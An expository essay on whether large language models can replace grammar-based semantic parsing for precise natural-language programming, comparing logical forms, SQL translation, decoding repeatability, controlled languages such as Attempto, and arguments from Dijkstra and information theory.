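# Can Large Language Models Replace Formal Parsing for Precise Programming in Natural Language?

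## Two ways to turn an English instruction into a program

Natural-language programming means writing instructions for a computer in an ordinary language such as English, instead of a programming language such as Python. *FASTRIC* (2025), a paper on writing more exact prompts for chatbots, briefly recounts the history of the idea. In 1978 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed it because English is too imprecise for computation. In the 1990s the makers of Attempto Controlled English tried to avoid this problem by accepting only a subset of English that a machine could parse. The subset lost much of what makes English natural to write, and it did not scale.

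For decades, researchers who wanted a computer to use the meaning of a sentence represented that meaning explicitly. The MIT researcher Kim divides the history into three periods in *Large Language Models & Symbolic Structures*. From about 1980 to 2013, programs first turned text into a symbolic structure and then worked on the structure. Between 2013 and 2018, neural networks learned to go straight from text to answer, one task at a time. Since 2018, most of the work has gone into adapting large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), then trained further to follow instructions. LLMs now write working code from requests in plain English, so we can test whether they supply the precision that people thought required a formal parser.

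Take an instruction that the owner of a small business might give to the billing system:

> Send a reminder to every customer with an unpaid invoice older than 30 days.

Most bookkeepers would act on this instruction without asking any questions. A computer can turn it into emails in more than one way, and each way fails differently.

### From a sentence to a formula

A grammar-based parser is a program that uses explicit rules to turn a sentence into a structure with a defined meaning. Often the structure is a logical form, a formula that states the sentence's meaning in a language with exact rules. For the reminder instruction it could look like this:

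```
∀x [ ( Customer(x) ∧ ∃y ( Invoice(y) ∧ BilledTo(y, x) ∧ Unpaid(y) ∧ Age(y) > 30 ) )
     → SendReminder(x) ]
```

In words, the formula is "for every x, if x is a customer and there is at least one y that is an invoice billed to x, unpaid and more than 30 days old, then send x a reminder." Ordinary software can then look up every x that fits the description and call the mail program once for each. The rules of the grammar derive the formula by assigning a piece of it to each word and each way of joining words.

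Parsers of this kind exist for a large part of English. One uses the English Resource Grammar, which *Scoring Both Directions* (Dan, 2026) describes as a hand-written computational grammar. Its processor, ACE, turns a sentence into a graph of the sentence's predicates and their arguments, in a notation called Minimal Recursion Semantics. To connect this graph to the billing system, somebody still has to specify that "invoice" refers to the rows of a particular table and that "older" compares today's date with one particular column.

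Kim describes the trade-off in machine translation. Explicit rules make a system controllable and interpretable but inflexible. A neural network that learns the whole task from examples is flexible but hard to control and interpret.

### From a sentence to the next token

An LLM produces text one token at a time, without first building a formula. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial, illustrates a single step with a toy example from a customer-support conversation. The text so far is "refund order please". The network turns those tokens into a list of numbers, then uses the list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A real model's vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the toy vocabulary has four, each naming an action the support system could take. The scores are 2.5 for `lookup_order`, 1.35 for `escalate_case`, 1.0 for `ask_clarify`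 and −1.0 for `deny_request`.

A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. With T at 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the toy system looks up the order in roughly two runs out of three and escalates the case in one out of five. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of `lookup_order` to 0.869, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 0.453. Real language models use this procedure, although the scores in this example are invented.

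A network trained only to predict text might continue the reminder sentence with another to-do item, since such sentences appear in to-do lists. To make the model a useful assistant, developers train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and on people's judgements of which of several responses is better. *FASTRIC* credits this further training, known as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, with getting models to treat a request as something to carry out. The model still scores tokens as before, but the training changes which tokens score well after a request.

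An LLM can then deal with the reminder instruction in two quite different ways. As a *translator*, it turns the instruction into code or a formula, and ordinary software runs the result. For a company that keeps its records in a database, the translation might be a query in SQL, the standard language for such databases:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT c.id, c.email
FROM customers AS c
JOIN invoices AS i ON i.customer_id = c.id
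WHERE i.paid_on IS NULL
  AND i.issued_on < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '30 days';
```

The `JOIN` line pairs each customer with each of that customer's invoices. The `WHERE` lines keep the pairs in which the invoice is unpaid and more than 30 days old. `DISTINCT` removes repeated rows. Omitting it causes no error, but a customer with two such invoices appears twice in the list, and a mail program that sends one message per row sends that customer two reminders. The logical form above avoids this problem because ∃y requires only that at least one such invoice exists, so a customer with five still satisfies the condition once. If a model omits `DISTINCT`, tests on customers with only one such invoice won't catch the mistake.

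*Natural Language Commanding via Program Synthesis* (Gandhi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a translator for Microsoft's Office applications. An LLM turns the user's command into a program in a small formal language designed for this task, and the applications run the program.

As an *interpreter*, the LLM carries out the instruction itself, with no formal program in between. In the loop Hydari and Iqbal describe, the model generates text, and the surrounding software reads an action out of it (a database lookup, say), performs the action, and adds the result to the model's input. For the reminders, the model would look through the invoices and then issue a send-email command for one customer after another. Nothing in this process corresponds to `DISTINCT`, so whether a customer with two old invoices gets one message or two depends on the tokens the model happens to generate when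 it reaches that customer. The toy example shows that a single different token can be enough to change the action.

In practice, the two uses mix. An agent (an LLM that runs in such a loop with tools) may write an SQL query to get the list, then compose and send the messages on its own.

### Four things people mean by "precise"

In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, Wolfram says of LLMs, "But it's not precise." The complaint is common, and Wolfram has a commercial interest in it because Wolfram sells a formal language for LLMs to use. It can mean at least four things, some of which can be true when others are false. Much of the disagreement over natural-language programming comes from people having different meanings in mind.

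Precision can mean *single meaning*: the system assigns the instruction exactly one defined meaning. Formal languages are designed for this. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) defines a formal language as one in which deterministic rules settle both which expressions are allowed and what each of them refers to. An expression can still leave some details open. The command `x = 1 + 2` fixes the value the computer stores but not where in memory it goes. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) suggests testing whether two competent readers recover the same content. Two programmers who read the SQL query above will agree on which customers it returns, but two bookkeepers who read the English sentence may disagree on whether a customer with two old invoices should get one reminder or one for each.

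When an LLM translates an English sentence into SQL, the query has a single meaning, but the sentence still doesn't, because another run or a slightly different wording may yield a different query with its own definite meaning. Monperrus also points out that a program has two readers, a person who recovers what it means and a machine that executes it, while natural-language text has only the person. Using an LLM as an interpreter is in effect an attempt to give English a machine reader too, though one that follows no written rules of meaning.

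*Repeatability*, a separate requirement, means that the same instruction and input always give the same result. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* argues that any layer replacing code must have it, because nobody can debug or build a business on software that may behave differently the next time. Greedy decoding, which sets the temperature to zero, does not guarantee it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

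This happens because computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last few digits can change which one the model picks. A user can therefore get a different answer because other people are using the same server. Getting "Queens" instead of "New York City" is harmless, but getting a query without `DISTINCT` instead of one with it would not be.

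This variation can be eliminated. When Thinking Machines made the order of the additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers matched, although a test run on a smaller model slowed from 26 seconds to 42. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a change in server load alone altered a model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Its fix reduces the slowdown, giving identical output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs. Repeatability therefore now depends mostly on whether the server's operator will accept slower output. Customers of a commercial model may have no say in this. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, so users cannot request greedy decoding.

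How the business owner uses the LLM also matters a great deal. With an LLM as translator, variation can enter only when the LLM writes the query, because the owner keeps that query and the database runs it every morning. An LLM as interpreter reads the English afresh each day and could read it differently each time. Even with the random draws fixed, Hydari and Iqbal stress, other things can still change. If someone pays an invoice overnight, for example, the list should change.

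Neither property implies the other. An LLM on a fully deterministic server can always return the same query for the same sentence, even though no rule defines what the sentence means. Conversely, a query that asks for any ten overdue customers, in no particular order, has one defined meaning but may return a different ten each time it runs.

The owner of the business probably cares most about *faithfulness*, which means that the result is what the writer of the instruction intended. Suppose a customer gets an invoice on 1 March and has 30 days to pay. On 2 April the invoice is 32 days old and two days overdue. A parser whose makers tied "older" to the date of issue will send this customer a reminder, and will do the same for every such customer every month. If the owner meant invoices 30 days past due, these reminders are all wrong, even though the parser is perfectly repeatable. The SQL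 query above makes the same choice by using the column `issued_on`. An LLM might well do better, because so much of the business writing it learned from counts days past the due date, but the owner cannot tell in advance from the instruction alone whether it will.

Wagner and colleagues distinguish between two reasons speakers leave out a detail. Sometimes speakers expect the listener to work it out from context, so a wrong guess is a failure. The starting date of the 30 days is a gap of this kind. At other times speakers do not care about the detail and any choice will do, as is probably the case with the subject line of the email. Wagner and colleagues also describe cases in between, such as preferences that people discover only when they see a result. For example, an owner may have no view about disputed invoices until an old client receives an automatic reminder in the middle of a dispute.

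The fourth sense is *checkability*, which means that a person or a program can verify what the system took the instruction to mean. Anyone who reads SQL can easily check the SQL query. A programmer can also invent a customer with two old invoices, run the query, and count the rows. The English Resource Grammar allows another kind of check. Dan notes that it can also turn a meaning representation back into an English sentence, which a person who knows no logic can read, although the new sentence may be as ambiguous as the old one.

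*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) presents Astrogator, a system for users in the same position. It works with Ansible, a language for setting up computers. The user confirms a formal statement of the task that reads rather like English, and the software checks the LLM's code against it. On a set of 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and caught 92% of the incorrect ones, which is useful, but the other 8% of incorrect programs got past the checker.

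An LLM used as an interpreter leaves much less to inspect. The owner can read a log of what it did, but only after the emails have been sent. The owner can also ask the model beforehand how it understands the instruction, but the reply is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that the model will act in line with it. However, being able to inspect a program is little help to an owner who does not check it. An owner who cannot read SQL, or who accepts `issued_on` without thinking about it, still gets the wrong reminders.

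### What an LLM would be replacing

"Replace" is ambiguous, as "precise" is. In one sense, an LLM could replace the parser and leave the formal language in place. For example, people would write English, the LLM would translate it into SQL, and the database would run the SQL as before. Astrogator and the Office system of Gandhi and colleagues both work this way. To replace the parser in this sense, the LLM has to be at least as good as a grammar at translating a sentence into the right formal expression, which people can still inspect.

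A bolder reading is that the LLM also replaces the formal language. The English instruction is then the program, the LLM runs it, and there is no SQL to check. The model itself would have to provide all four kinds of precision, or users would have to do without some of them.

People can also write for an LLM and a formal parser in the same program, without one replacing the other. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a Python program contains English prompts that can read and change its variables. A programmer could use Python to select the overdue customers, which must be done exactly, and an English prompt to word each reminder. Programs may run more slowly this way, with running times between 0.4 and 4.3 times those of versions that connect the prompts and code by hand. Wagner and colleagues argue for such mixtures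 in general, with English for the loose parts of a task and formal notation for the strict ones.

One view is that English can now serve as the programming language. The other is that exact work needs a formal language. An older version of the second view adds that translating English into a formal language requires an explicit grammar.

The best-known advocate in the first camp is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Conffab's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) quotes a talk in which he describes LLMs as a new kind of computer that people program in English. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has even said "The new programming language is called Human", a line that Wagner and colleagues quote in order to dispute it. Karpathy is more cautious than that slogan. Wang's notes on the same talk, *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), include a programmer's joke that a demo has to work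 once and a product has to work every time, and they report Karpathy's advice to keep people checking what the models produce.

In the other camp, Marcus answered Karpathy in early 2024, in *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, that formal languages exist because they let programmers specify exactly what they want. Wolfram would give the LLM such a language as a tool to call. Both defend the formal language that the instruction is translated into, rather than hand-written grammars of English. Even if an LLM replaced the parser entirely, the two camps would still disagree about whether a formal language such as SQL is needed.

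## How grammar-based parsers assign exact meanings, and where they stop

The belief that translating English into a formal language requires an explicit grammar rests on the principle of compositionality. According to this principle, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011), a phrase's meaning depends only on the meanings of its parts and how the syntax joins them. In arithmetic, for example, anyone who knows what the numerals, brackets, + and × mean can work out 3 × (5 + 4) without having seen it before. If English is also compositional, a finite list of word meanings and a few rules for joining them will give a meaning to every sentence the rules accept, including sentences nobody has written yet.

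The logician Richard Montague set out to show that English could be handled like this. Words such as "every" and "a" were the hard part, because "customer" picks out a set of people but it isn't obvious what "every customer" stands for. *Compositionality in Montague Grammar* points out that Montague both stated the principle and wrote working grammars to show that it could cope with such words. The best known is in *The proper treatment of quantification in ordinary English* (1973).

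### Building a formula word by word

Categorial grammars show the principle most clearly because almost everything in them is in the dictionary. Each word's entry gives its meaning and a category that determines what the word can combine with. The notation below follows *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2005). N stands for a noun and NP for a noun phrase. A word of category A/B needs a B on its right to become an A, and a word of category A\B needs a B on its left.

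The meanings are functions. The expression λx.Customer(x) is the function that takes a thing x and returns "true" if x is a customer. For the phrase "customer with an unpaid invoice", a grammar for the billing system could have these entries:

```
customer  :=  N          :  λx. Customer(x)
invoice   :=  N          :  λy. Invoice(y)
unpaid    :=  N/N        :  λf.λy. f(y) ∧ Unpaid(y)
an        :=  NP/N       :  λf.λg. ∃y ( f(y) ∧ g(y) )
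with      :=  (N\N)/NP   :  λq.λf.λx. f(x) ∧ q( λy. BilledTo(y, x) )
```

Two rules join neighbouring phrases. Each applies the meaning of one phrase, as a function, to the meaning of the other:

```
A/B : f    B : g      ⇒   A : f(g)
B : g      A\B : f    ⇒   A : f(g)
```

The derivation then takes four steps:

```
1.  unpaid + invoice     N     λy. Invoice(y) ∧ Unpaid(y)
2.  an + line 1          NP    λg. ∃y ( Invoice(y) ∧ Unpaid(y) ∧ g(y) )
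3.  with + line 2        N\N   λf.λx. f(x) ∧ ∃y ( Invoice(y) ∧ Unpaid(y) ∧ BilledTo(y, x) )
4.  customer + line 3    N     λx. Customer(x) ∧ ∃y ( Invoice(y) ∧ Unpaid(y) ∧ BilledTo(y, x) )
```

Line 2 contains Montague's answer to the puzzle about "every" and "a". The phrase "an unpaid invoice" stands for a function, not a particular invoice. The function takes a property g and returns "true" if at least one unpaid invoice has it. In line 3, the word "with" supplies the property of being billed to x. Line 4 is the description of the customers from the previous section's formula, without the condition on age. A few more entries of the same kind, including one for "every", would complete the instruction.

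No step in the derivation involves a guess, and anyone can check the result by hand. But somebody had to decide that "with" means `BilledTo`, which is right for "a customer with an invoice" but wrong for "a customer with a complaint". The derivation is only as good as the word entries, which a person or a learning program has to supply.

### One sentence, many readings

The phrase above has one derivation because it is short and each word has a single entry. Longer instructions leave more open. In "Send the reminder to the customer", the words "to the customer" most naturally go with "send" and name the recipient. They could also go with "the reminder", as in "the letter to the editor", and then the sentence leaves out who is to receive it. If the instruction goes on "with the invoice", there are five ways to attach the two phrases:

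| "to the customer" goes with | "with the invoice" goes with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| send | send | The customer gets the reminder, and the invoice goes along with it |
| send | the customer | The reminder goes to whichever customer has the invoice |
| the reminder | send | A reminder addressed to the customer goes out, along with the invoice |
| the reminder | the reminder | A reminder that is addressed to the customer and contains the invoice goes out |
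| the reminder | the customer | A reminder addressed to whichever customer has the invoice goes out |

Adding "from March" brings the number to 14. Each new phrase can attach to the verb or to an earlier noun, provided that the attachments do not cross, and every noun it brings in is one more place for the next phrase to attach. With n such phrases after the object, the number of attachments is

```
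(2n+2)! / ( (n+1)! · (n+2)! )
```

which gives 2, 5, 14 and 42 for one to four phrases and 4,862 for eight. Mathematicians call this series the Catalan numbers. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, applied it to sentences like the one in their subtitle, "How to Put the Block in the Box on the Table". In their experience with a working parser, some quite natural sentences had hundreds of syntax trees, and perhaps thousands.

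Most of these trees describe readings that no person would notice. But the readings in the first two rows of the table are both sensible, and they would make the billing system do different things.

Quantifiers multiply the readings again. "Send a reminder to every customer" has two logical forms even when all the attachments are settled:

```
∀x ( Customer(x) → ∃r ( Reminder(r) ∧ Send(r, x) ) )
∃r ( Reminder(r) ∧ ∀x ( Customer(x) → Send(r, x) ) )
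```

Under the first formula, each customer gets a reminder, and the reminders can differ. Under the second, a single reminder goes to all of them, which could mean one email with every late payer's address at the top. The formula in the previous section did not show this choice because it treated `SendReminder` as one action. A sentence with three quantifiers can have up to six quantifier orders, although some are usually equivalent and the grammar may rule out others.

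A grammar of ordinary English gives an instruction a list of exact meanings. A bookkeeper would choose the first formula without hesitating because customers should not see one another's debts, but that fact about business doesn't belong in a grammar. Something outside the grammar has to make the choice, and designers have mostly used either statistics or fixed conventions.

### Parsers that learned their entries from examples

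Zettlemoyer and Collins used the statistical approach, and their program also learned most of its dictionary. It trained on English questions paired with logical forms. For example, "What states border Texas" was paired with λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas). The data did not show which word contributed which part of the formula.

The program learned this by generating far more entries than it needed and then discarding most of them. Given "Utah borders Idaho" and its formula, it paired every run of words in the sentence with every category that the formula could supply. This produced the right entry for "borders", along with wrong ones, such as "borders" as a name for Idaho. It then parsed the sentence with all the candidates, kept only the entries used in the highest-scoring derivations that reached the correct formula, adjusted the weights and repeated. On the geography questions, this cut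 the average number of candidate entries per example from 393.8 to 5.1. One of the entries it kept was for "the largest", which picks the member of a set with the greatest area.

The weights also settle ambiguity. "New York", for instance, can have one entry for the city and another for the state. The parser gives each derivation a probability:

```
P(L, T | S) = exp( θ · f(L, T, S) ) / Σ exp( θ · f(L′, T′, S) )
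```

Here S is the sentence, L is a logical form, and T is the derivation, the tree of steps that leads to L. The function f counts how often the derivation uses each dictionary entry, θ holds the learned weights, and the sum runs over all derivations the grammar allows. Since different derivations can lead to the same logical form, the parser adds up their probabilities and returns the logical form with the highest total.

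Like an LLM, this parser uses a softmax to score candidates, but it scores complete derivations that each end in a definite formula, whereas an LLM scores tokens, most of which have no defined meaning on their own. The parser still chooses between two readings using patterns in its training data, so it can be wrong for the same sort of reason as an LLM.

The main test was Geo880, a set of 880 questions to a database of United States geography. The questions are harder than the subject suggests, such as one MacCartney quotes, "what rivers flow through states that border the state with the largest population?" The parser was trained on 600 questions and tested on the other 280. When it gave an answer, the whole logical form was correct 96.25% of the time, compared with 89.92% for COCKTAIL, an earlier system that started with a much fuller dictionary. Across all 280 test questions, the new parser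 was right on 79.29%, or 222 questions. It got about 9 wrong and gave no answer to nearly 50.

Giving no answer is a fairly good way for a billing system to fail, because the user knows to rephrase but may never notice a wrong query. Still, the program failed on some well-formed questions in ordinary English, even though they were all about one small database. During development it could not parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run", because none of its entries allowed "run" to connect with a "through" at the front of the sentence.

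MacCartney (2014), in *From utterances to logical forms*, credits this work with starting the "modern era" of semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into logical forms or runnable queries. *Online Learning of Relaxed CCG Grammars for Parsing to Logical Form*, a later paper by the same two researchers, addresses the rigidity by letting the parser break grammar rules with a learned penalty, for example by accepting words in an unusual order. On ATIS, a set of queries to a flight database, this version scored 86% for completely correct analyses, on a measure that combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of all questions it gets right.

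Later researchers replaced the grammar with neural networks that write the logical form directly. In *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations*, Zhang, Bouma and Bos (2025) call the results on open-ended text impressive, but found that these parsers sometimes make a symbol just by copying letters from the sentence, or default to a word's most common sense. The output still looks like logic, but its parts don't each come from a dictionary entry.

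### Restricting English instead of covering it

The other way to avoid choosing among readings is to fix each sentence's reading in advance. A controlled natural language is a restricted subset of English, or of another language, whose designers want every accepted sentence to have one meaning. (Some people use the term more loosely, for simplified English in technical manuals.) *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* lists 100 of them based on English, the earliest from 1930. *Controlled Natural Language and Opportunities for Standardization* treats the syllogisms of traditional logic as a complete controlled language with only four sentence patterns. That language includes "Every debtor is a customer" but not "Most debtors are customers", which fits none of the patterns.

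Attempto Controlled English, from the University of Zurich, is far larger, and software translates it into logic. It accepts this sentence:

> Every customer who has an unpaid invoice receives a reminder.

It rejects this one, because its verbs must be in the present tense:

> Every customer who had an unpaid invoice received a reminder.

Attempto removes the ambiguities described above with fixed rules. A phrase beginning with "with" attaches to the verb, never to the noun before it, and whichever quantifier comes first in the sentence takes the wider scope. In "A clerk sends a reminder to every customer with an unpaid invoice", there is therefore one reminder for everybody, because "a reminder" comes before "every customer". The unpaid invoice describes the sending, not the customers, because "with" attaches to "sends". This is the only meaning Attempto allows, and hardly any English speaker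 would intend it. The writer can fix the sentence by replacing "with" with "who has" and putting "every" first, as in the accepted sentence above, but only after noticing the problem.

Designers find it hard to write error messages that explain why the parser rejected a sentence, because a newcomer may type anything that English allows. Some editors prevent these errors by listing the words that can come next at each point in the sentence, but this makes writing feel more like working through a menu.

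*Linguine* (2025) presents a new language of this type and places it in a line that includes COBOL, AppleScript and Inform 7. COBOL gave business programs English verbs and clauses, but according to the paper, its sprawling grammar left room for ambiguity. In Inform 7, a language for writing text adventures, the code "The Kitchen is a room. A lamp is in the Kitchen." creates a room and puts a lamp in it. This style suits the subject well because text adventures consist largely of rooms, objects and rules about them, which people already describe in short, plain sentences. Even so, Inform's manual warns that the source text only looks like natural language and that many reasonable-sounding sentences will not work.

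Stated, a proof of concept now at version 0.1, is the strictest of these. It compiles restricted English into the programming language Go without using a language model. The promise on its website is "One meaning or a compiler error". The sample program on the site filters a list of numbers and includes the sentence "Retain each value only when it is greater than the threshold." The compiler turns this into the Go condition `if value > threshold`, which a programmer can read and test. Under the site's rules, a request such as "double the big ones" has to fail, because every accepted phrase must come from the fixed grammar and vocabulary, and neither defines what counts as big.

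Anybody who reads English can follow the sentence about the threshold, so a Stated program is still mostly English to its reader. But an author must learn which phrasings the compiler accepts and think about details such as the order of the list, so writing Stated means learning a programming language. For example, the sample program collects values "in encounter order into a fresh sequence", and where most people would write "and double it", it has "Replace each retained value with the doubled value of that value". The owner of the small business could check a Stated program more easily than an SQL query, but would probably need about as much training to write Stated as to write SQL.

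Attempto's resemblance to English also makes it easy to misread. A reader who sees "with an unpaid invoice" has no reason to look up what it means and will quite likely get it wrong, whereas nobody assumes they know what SQL's `LEFT JOIN` does without looking it up.

### The case for writing rules by hand today

A few developers still argue for hand-written parsers of less restricted language. *Digestion Algorithm in Hierarchical Symbolic Forests* (You, 2024) argues that neural networks are hard to interpret, which limits their use where mistakes have serious consequences. It proposes a parser that handles Chinese commands in one narrow setting at a time. The parser uses a two-layer dictionary and a set of sentence frames (patterns with slots) to reduce different phrasings of a command to a standard form. The system needs no training data and takes up about 1.6 megabytes, so it can run on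 cheap hardware without a network connection.

Those are real advantages for a device that has to understand a few dozen commands. But the paper gives no accuracy figure, so readers can't tell how many of real users' commands the system would handle. The paper's comparison with LLMs doesn't help, because an LLM, ChatGLM-4, generated the table's LLM entries. The system also has no way to handle mistakes in the input, and it cannot learn.

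VisualText makes NLP++, a programming language for writing text analyzers. Its *Comparing LLMs with NLP++* argues more broadly that an analyzer written in NLP++ always gives the same output, runs cheaply on a local machine, and can be inspected and repaired, whereas an LLM can never be fully trusted. Repeatability is now a weaker argument for NLP++, since operators can make LLMs repeatable too if they accept slower output. Repair is a stronger one, because a programmer can find and change the rule that made an NLP++ analyzer misread a sentence, while an LLM has no such rule.

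But a repair can make other sentences ambiguous. Suppose the owner writes "Send a copy with the reminder", and the parser fails because the only entry for "with" in the five-word grammar above attaches to nouns. The programmer adds a second entry that attaches to verbs. The new sentence now works, but the original instruction about customers with an unpaid invoice has gained a reading in which the invoice goes out with the email. This is the central difficulty with coverage, the share of the sentences people actually write that a system can handle. Rules that let in more English also tend to add readings to sentences that worked before, so the wider a grammar's coverage, the more it depends on whatever ranks the readings.

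Another limit of grammar-based parsers is the labour they require. VisualText concedes that people must build every analyzer by hand and encode all the possible cases for its task. Its answer is a foundation with a decade-long plan to assemble shared dictionaries, world knowledge and rules for every language, after which NLP++ would work out of the box. VisualText compares NLP++ today to the early days of SQL. The comparison is not very reassuring, because SQL's designers could decide what counted as a valid query, while nobody can decide what counts as English. Even a grammar as large as the English Resource Grammar needs some of this labour for each new application.

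In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, Coppola (2026) defends formal grammar but blames its decline on the labour it required. In Coppola's account, the logic was sound, but linguists had to write every rule and dictionary entry, so coverage grew only as fast as they could work. Coppola proposes that LLMs now draft the rules and entries while people review them. This seems plausible given how much working code LLMs already write, and it would remove much of the old objection about labour.

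It would not solve the problem of choosing among readings. Coppola's own grammar produces the correct logical form for all 33 sentences in a small test set, but only after an LLM has removed the ambiguity from each sentence, which includes deciding what each prepositional phrase attaches to.

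## Arguments that English itself is too imprecise to program in

If a machine could always choose the same reading of a sentence as a sensible bookkeeper, it would solve the problem that hand-written grammars get stuck on. Some people think English would still be a poor language to program in, however good the model is, because the imprecision starts with the person writing it.

### Dijkstra's essay

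The best-known version of this argument is Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978). People had long complained that computers carry out even obviously mistaken instructions literally, and some hoped for machines that would take instructions in English or Dutch. They reasoned that people would have less work if the machine did more of it. Dijkstra replies that this follows only if the formal symbols are what makes programming hard.

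The essay's argument begins with interfaces, the points at which two parties hand work to each other. A new interface divides the work differently, but it also requires both sides to communicate across it, and that added work can grow for both at once. An owner who dictates billing rules in English doesn't have to write SQL, but does have to guess how the machine interpreted the rules, check the results and rephrase.

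Dijkstra then argues that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, that algebra in the Islamic world died when it went back to prose, and that Europe moved ahead thanks to the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. The essay makes this argument in one sentence and considers no other explanation, so it is weak evidence about history, though the effect of notation on an individual person is easier to check.

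A step in a formal text is legitimate if it follows a few simple rules, and Dijkstra argues that these rules exclude nonsense that people can hardly avoid in prose. Take a rule that the owner of the business might write:

> Set every customer's discount five points above the average discount.

The rule "every customer's discount must be 5 more than the average discount" sounds generous and clear, but no set of discounts can satisfy it. If d is a customer's discount and a is the average, then d = a + 5 for every customer. The average must then also equal a + 5, which gives a = a + 5, and no number satisfies that equation. Most readers of the English sentence would miss the mistake, which two lines of school algebra expose. Dijkstra argued that the "naturalness" of our native languages comes down to how easily we can use them to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

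Programming languages give less protection than algebra. An SQL command for this rule would add five to the old average and run without an error. If the owner ran it every month, everybody's discount would rise by five points each time. Dijkstra admits that a computer will carry out nonsense in any language, and credits the newer programming languages of the time only with turning many silly mistakes into error messages.

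Dijkstra's essay ends with a guess that machines programmed in our native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". The guess about making them has held up poorly. He thought it might take a few thousand years to build a good enough interface from ordinary language, but LLMs that turn English into working code arrived in less than fifty. The rest of his argument is about the writer, who still has to do extra work to communicate, lacks a notation to think with, and may not notice nonsense.

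A better model can help with some of this. An LLM that works through the algebra can warn the owner that the discount rule contradicts itself, without the owner ever seeing the symbols. So Dijkstra makes a good case that somebody has to reason in symbols, but a weaker one that it has to be the person giving the instructions.

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students build small web applications by prompting an LLM, without ever seeing the code. Students who did better on a computer science test built better applications (a correlation of 0.39), and so did better writers (0.29). The link with computer science remained after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability. If notation were all that made programming hard, knowing computer science should not help people who never see any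 code. The study supports Dijkstra only modestly, because the two correlations correspond to about 15% and 8% of the variation in scores for the applications, and most of the variation has other sources.

### When English takes longer than code

Gabriella Gonzalez's blog post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) applies Dijkstra's point about interfaces to today's coding agents. Gonzalez argues that an English specification precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to turn into code, or something very like it. The post's example is Symphony, OpenAI's program for managing coding agents. OpenAI published Symphony with a specification and invited people to have their own agents build the program from it in any programming language. The specification lists database fields, gives formulas for the delay between retries, and includes pseudocode.

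Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty code repository. One attempt with a model from early 2026 doesn't prove much. The specification is also only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code for the program, so it would save a lot of writing if it worked. It remains unclear how short an English description can be before it no longer determines the program.

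Wagner and colleagues answer with a theorem. They imagine a user who has a particular output Y in mind, such as an exact image or program. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to identify Y using the best possible encoding. If there are 1,024 equally likely outputs, H(Y) is 10 bits.

*Task specificity*, σ, is the least information about Y that a result must carry to be acceptable with high probability:

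```
σ = minimum of I(Y; Ŷ)   such that   P( Ŷ is acceptable ) > 1 − ε
```

Here Ŷ is the result the user gets, I(Y; Ŷ) is the information it carries about Y, and ε is a small tolerated chance of failure. If 32 of the 1,024 outputs are acceptable, σ is about log₂(1,024/32), or 5 bits. It is 0 if every output is acceptable, and H(Y) if only the exact output is.

The *translation gap*, Δ, is the price of describing a specialized subject in a general-purpose language. An efficient code gives short descriptions to whatever it treats as common. Most bananas in pictures are yellow, but people seldom write "yellow banana", because the color goes without saying. A code fitted to English text would therefore spend too many bits on "yellow". The formula for the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly a code built for one distribution fits another:

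```
Δ = Σ p_M(y) · log₂( p_M(y) / p_NL(y) )
```

Here, p_M is how often each output occurs in the subject area, and p_NL is the frequency that English implies for it. Wagner and colleagues also prove that the average gap grows with the variety of subjects a language must cover. *Redundancy*, R, is the number of bits by which a formal description exceeds the minimum, H(Y).

The theorem compares two costs:

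```
English:   L_NL      ≥  σ + Δ
Formal:    L_formal  =  H(Y) + R

They meet at   σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ
```

The English bound holds because the model gets information about Y only from the description, and no processing can add what the description lacks. The description must therefore carry at least σ bits, and expressing them in English takes Δ more. The formal description states everything about Y, whether or not the task requires it.

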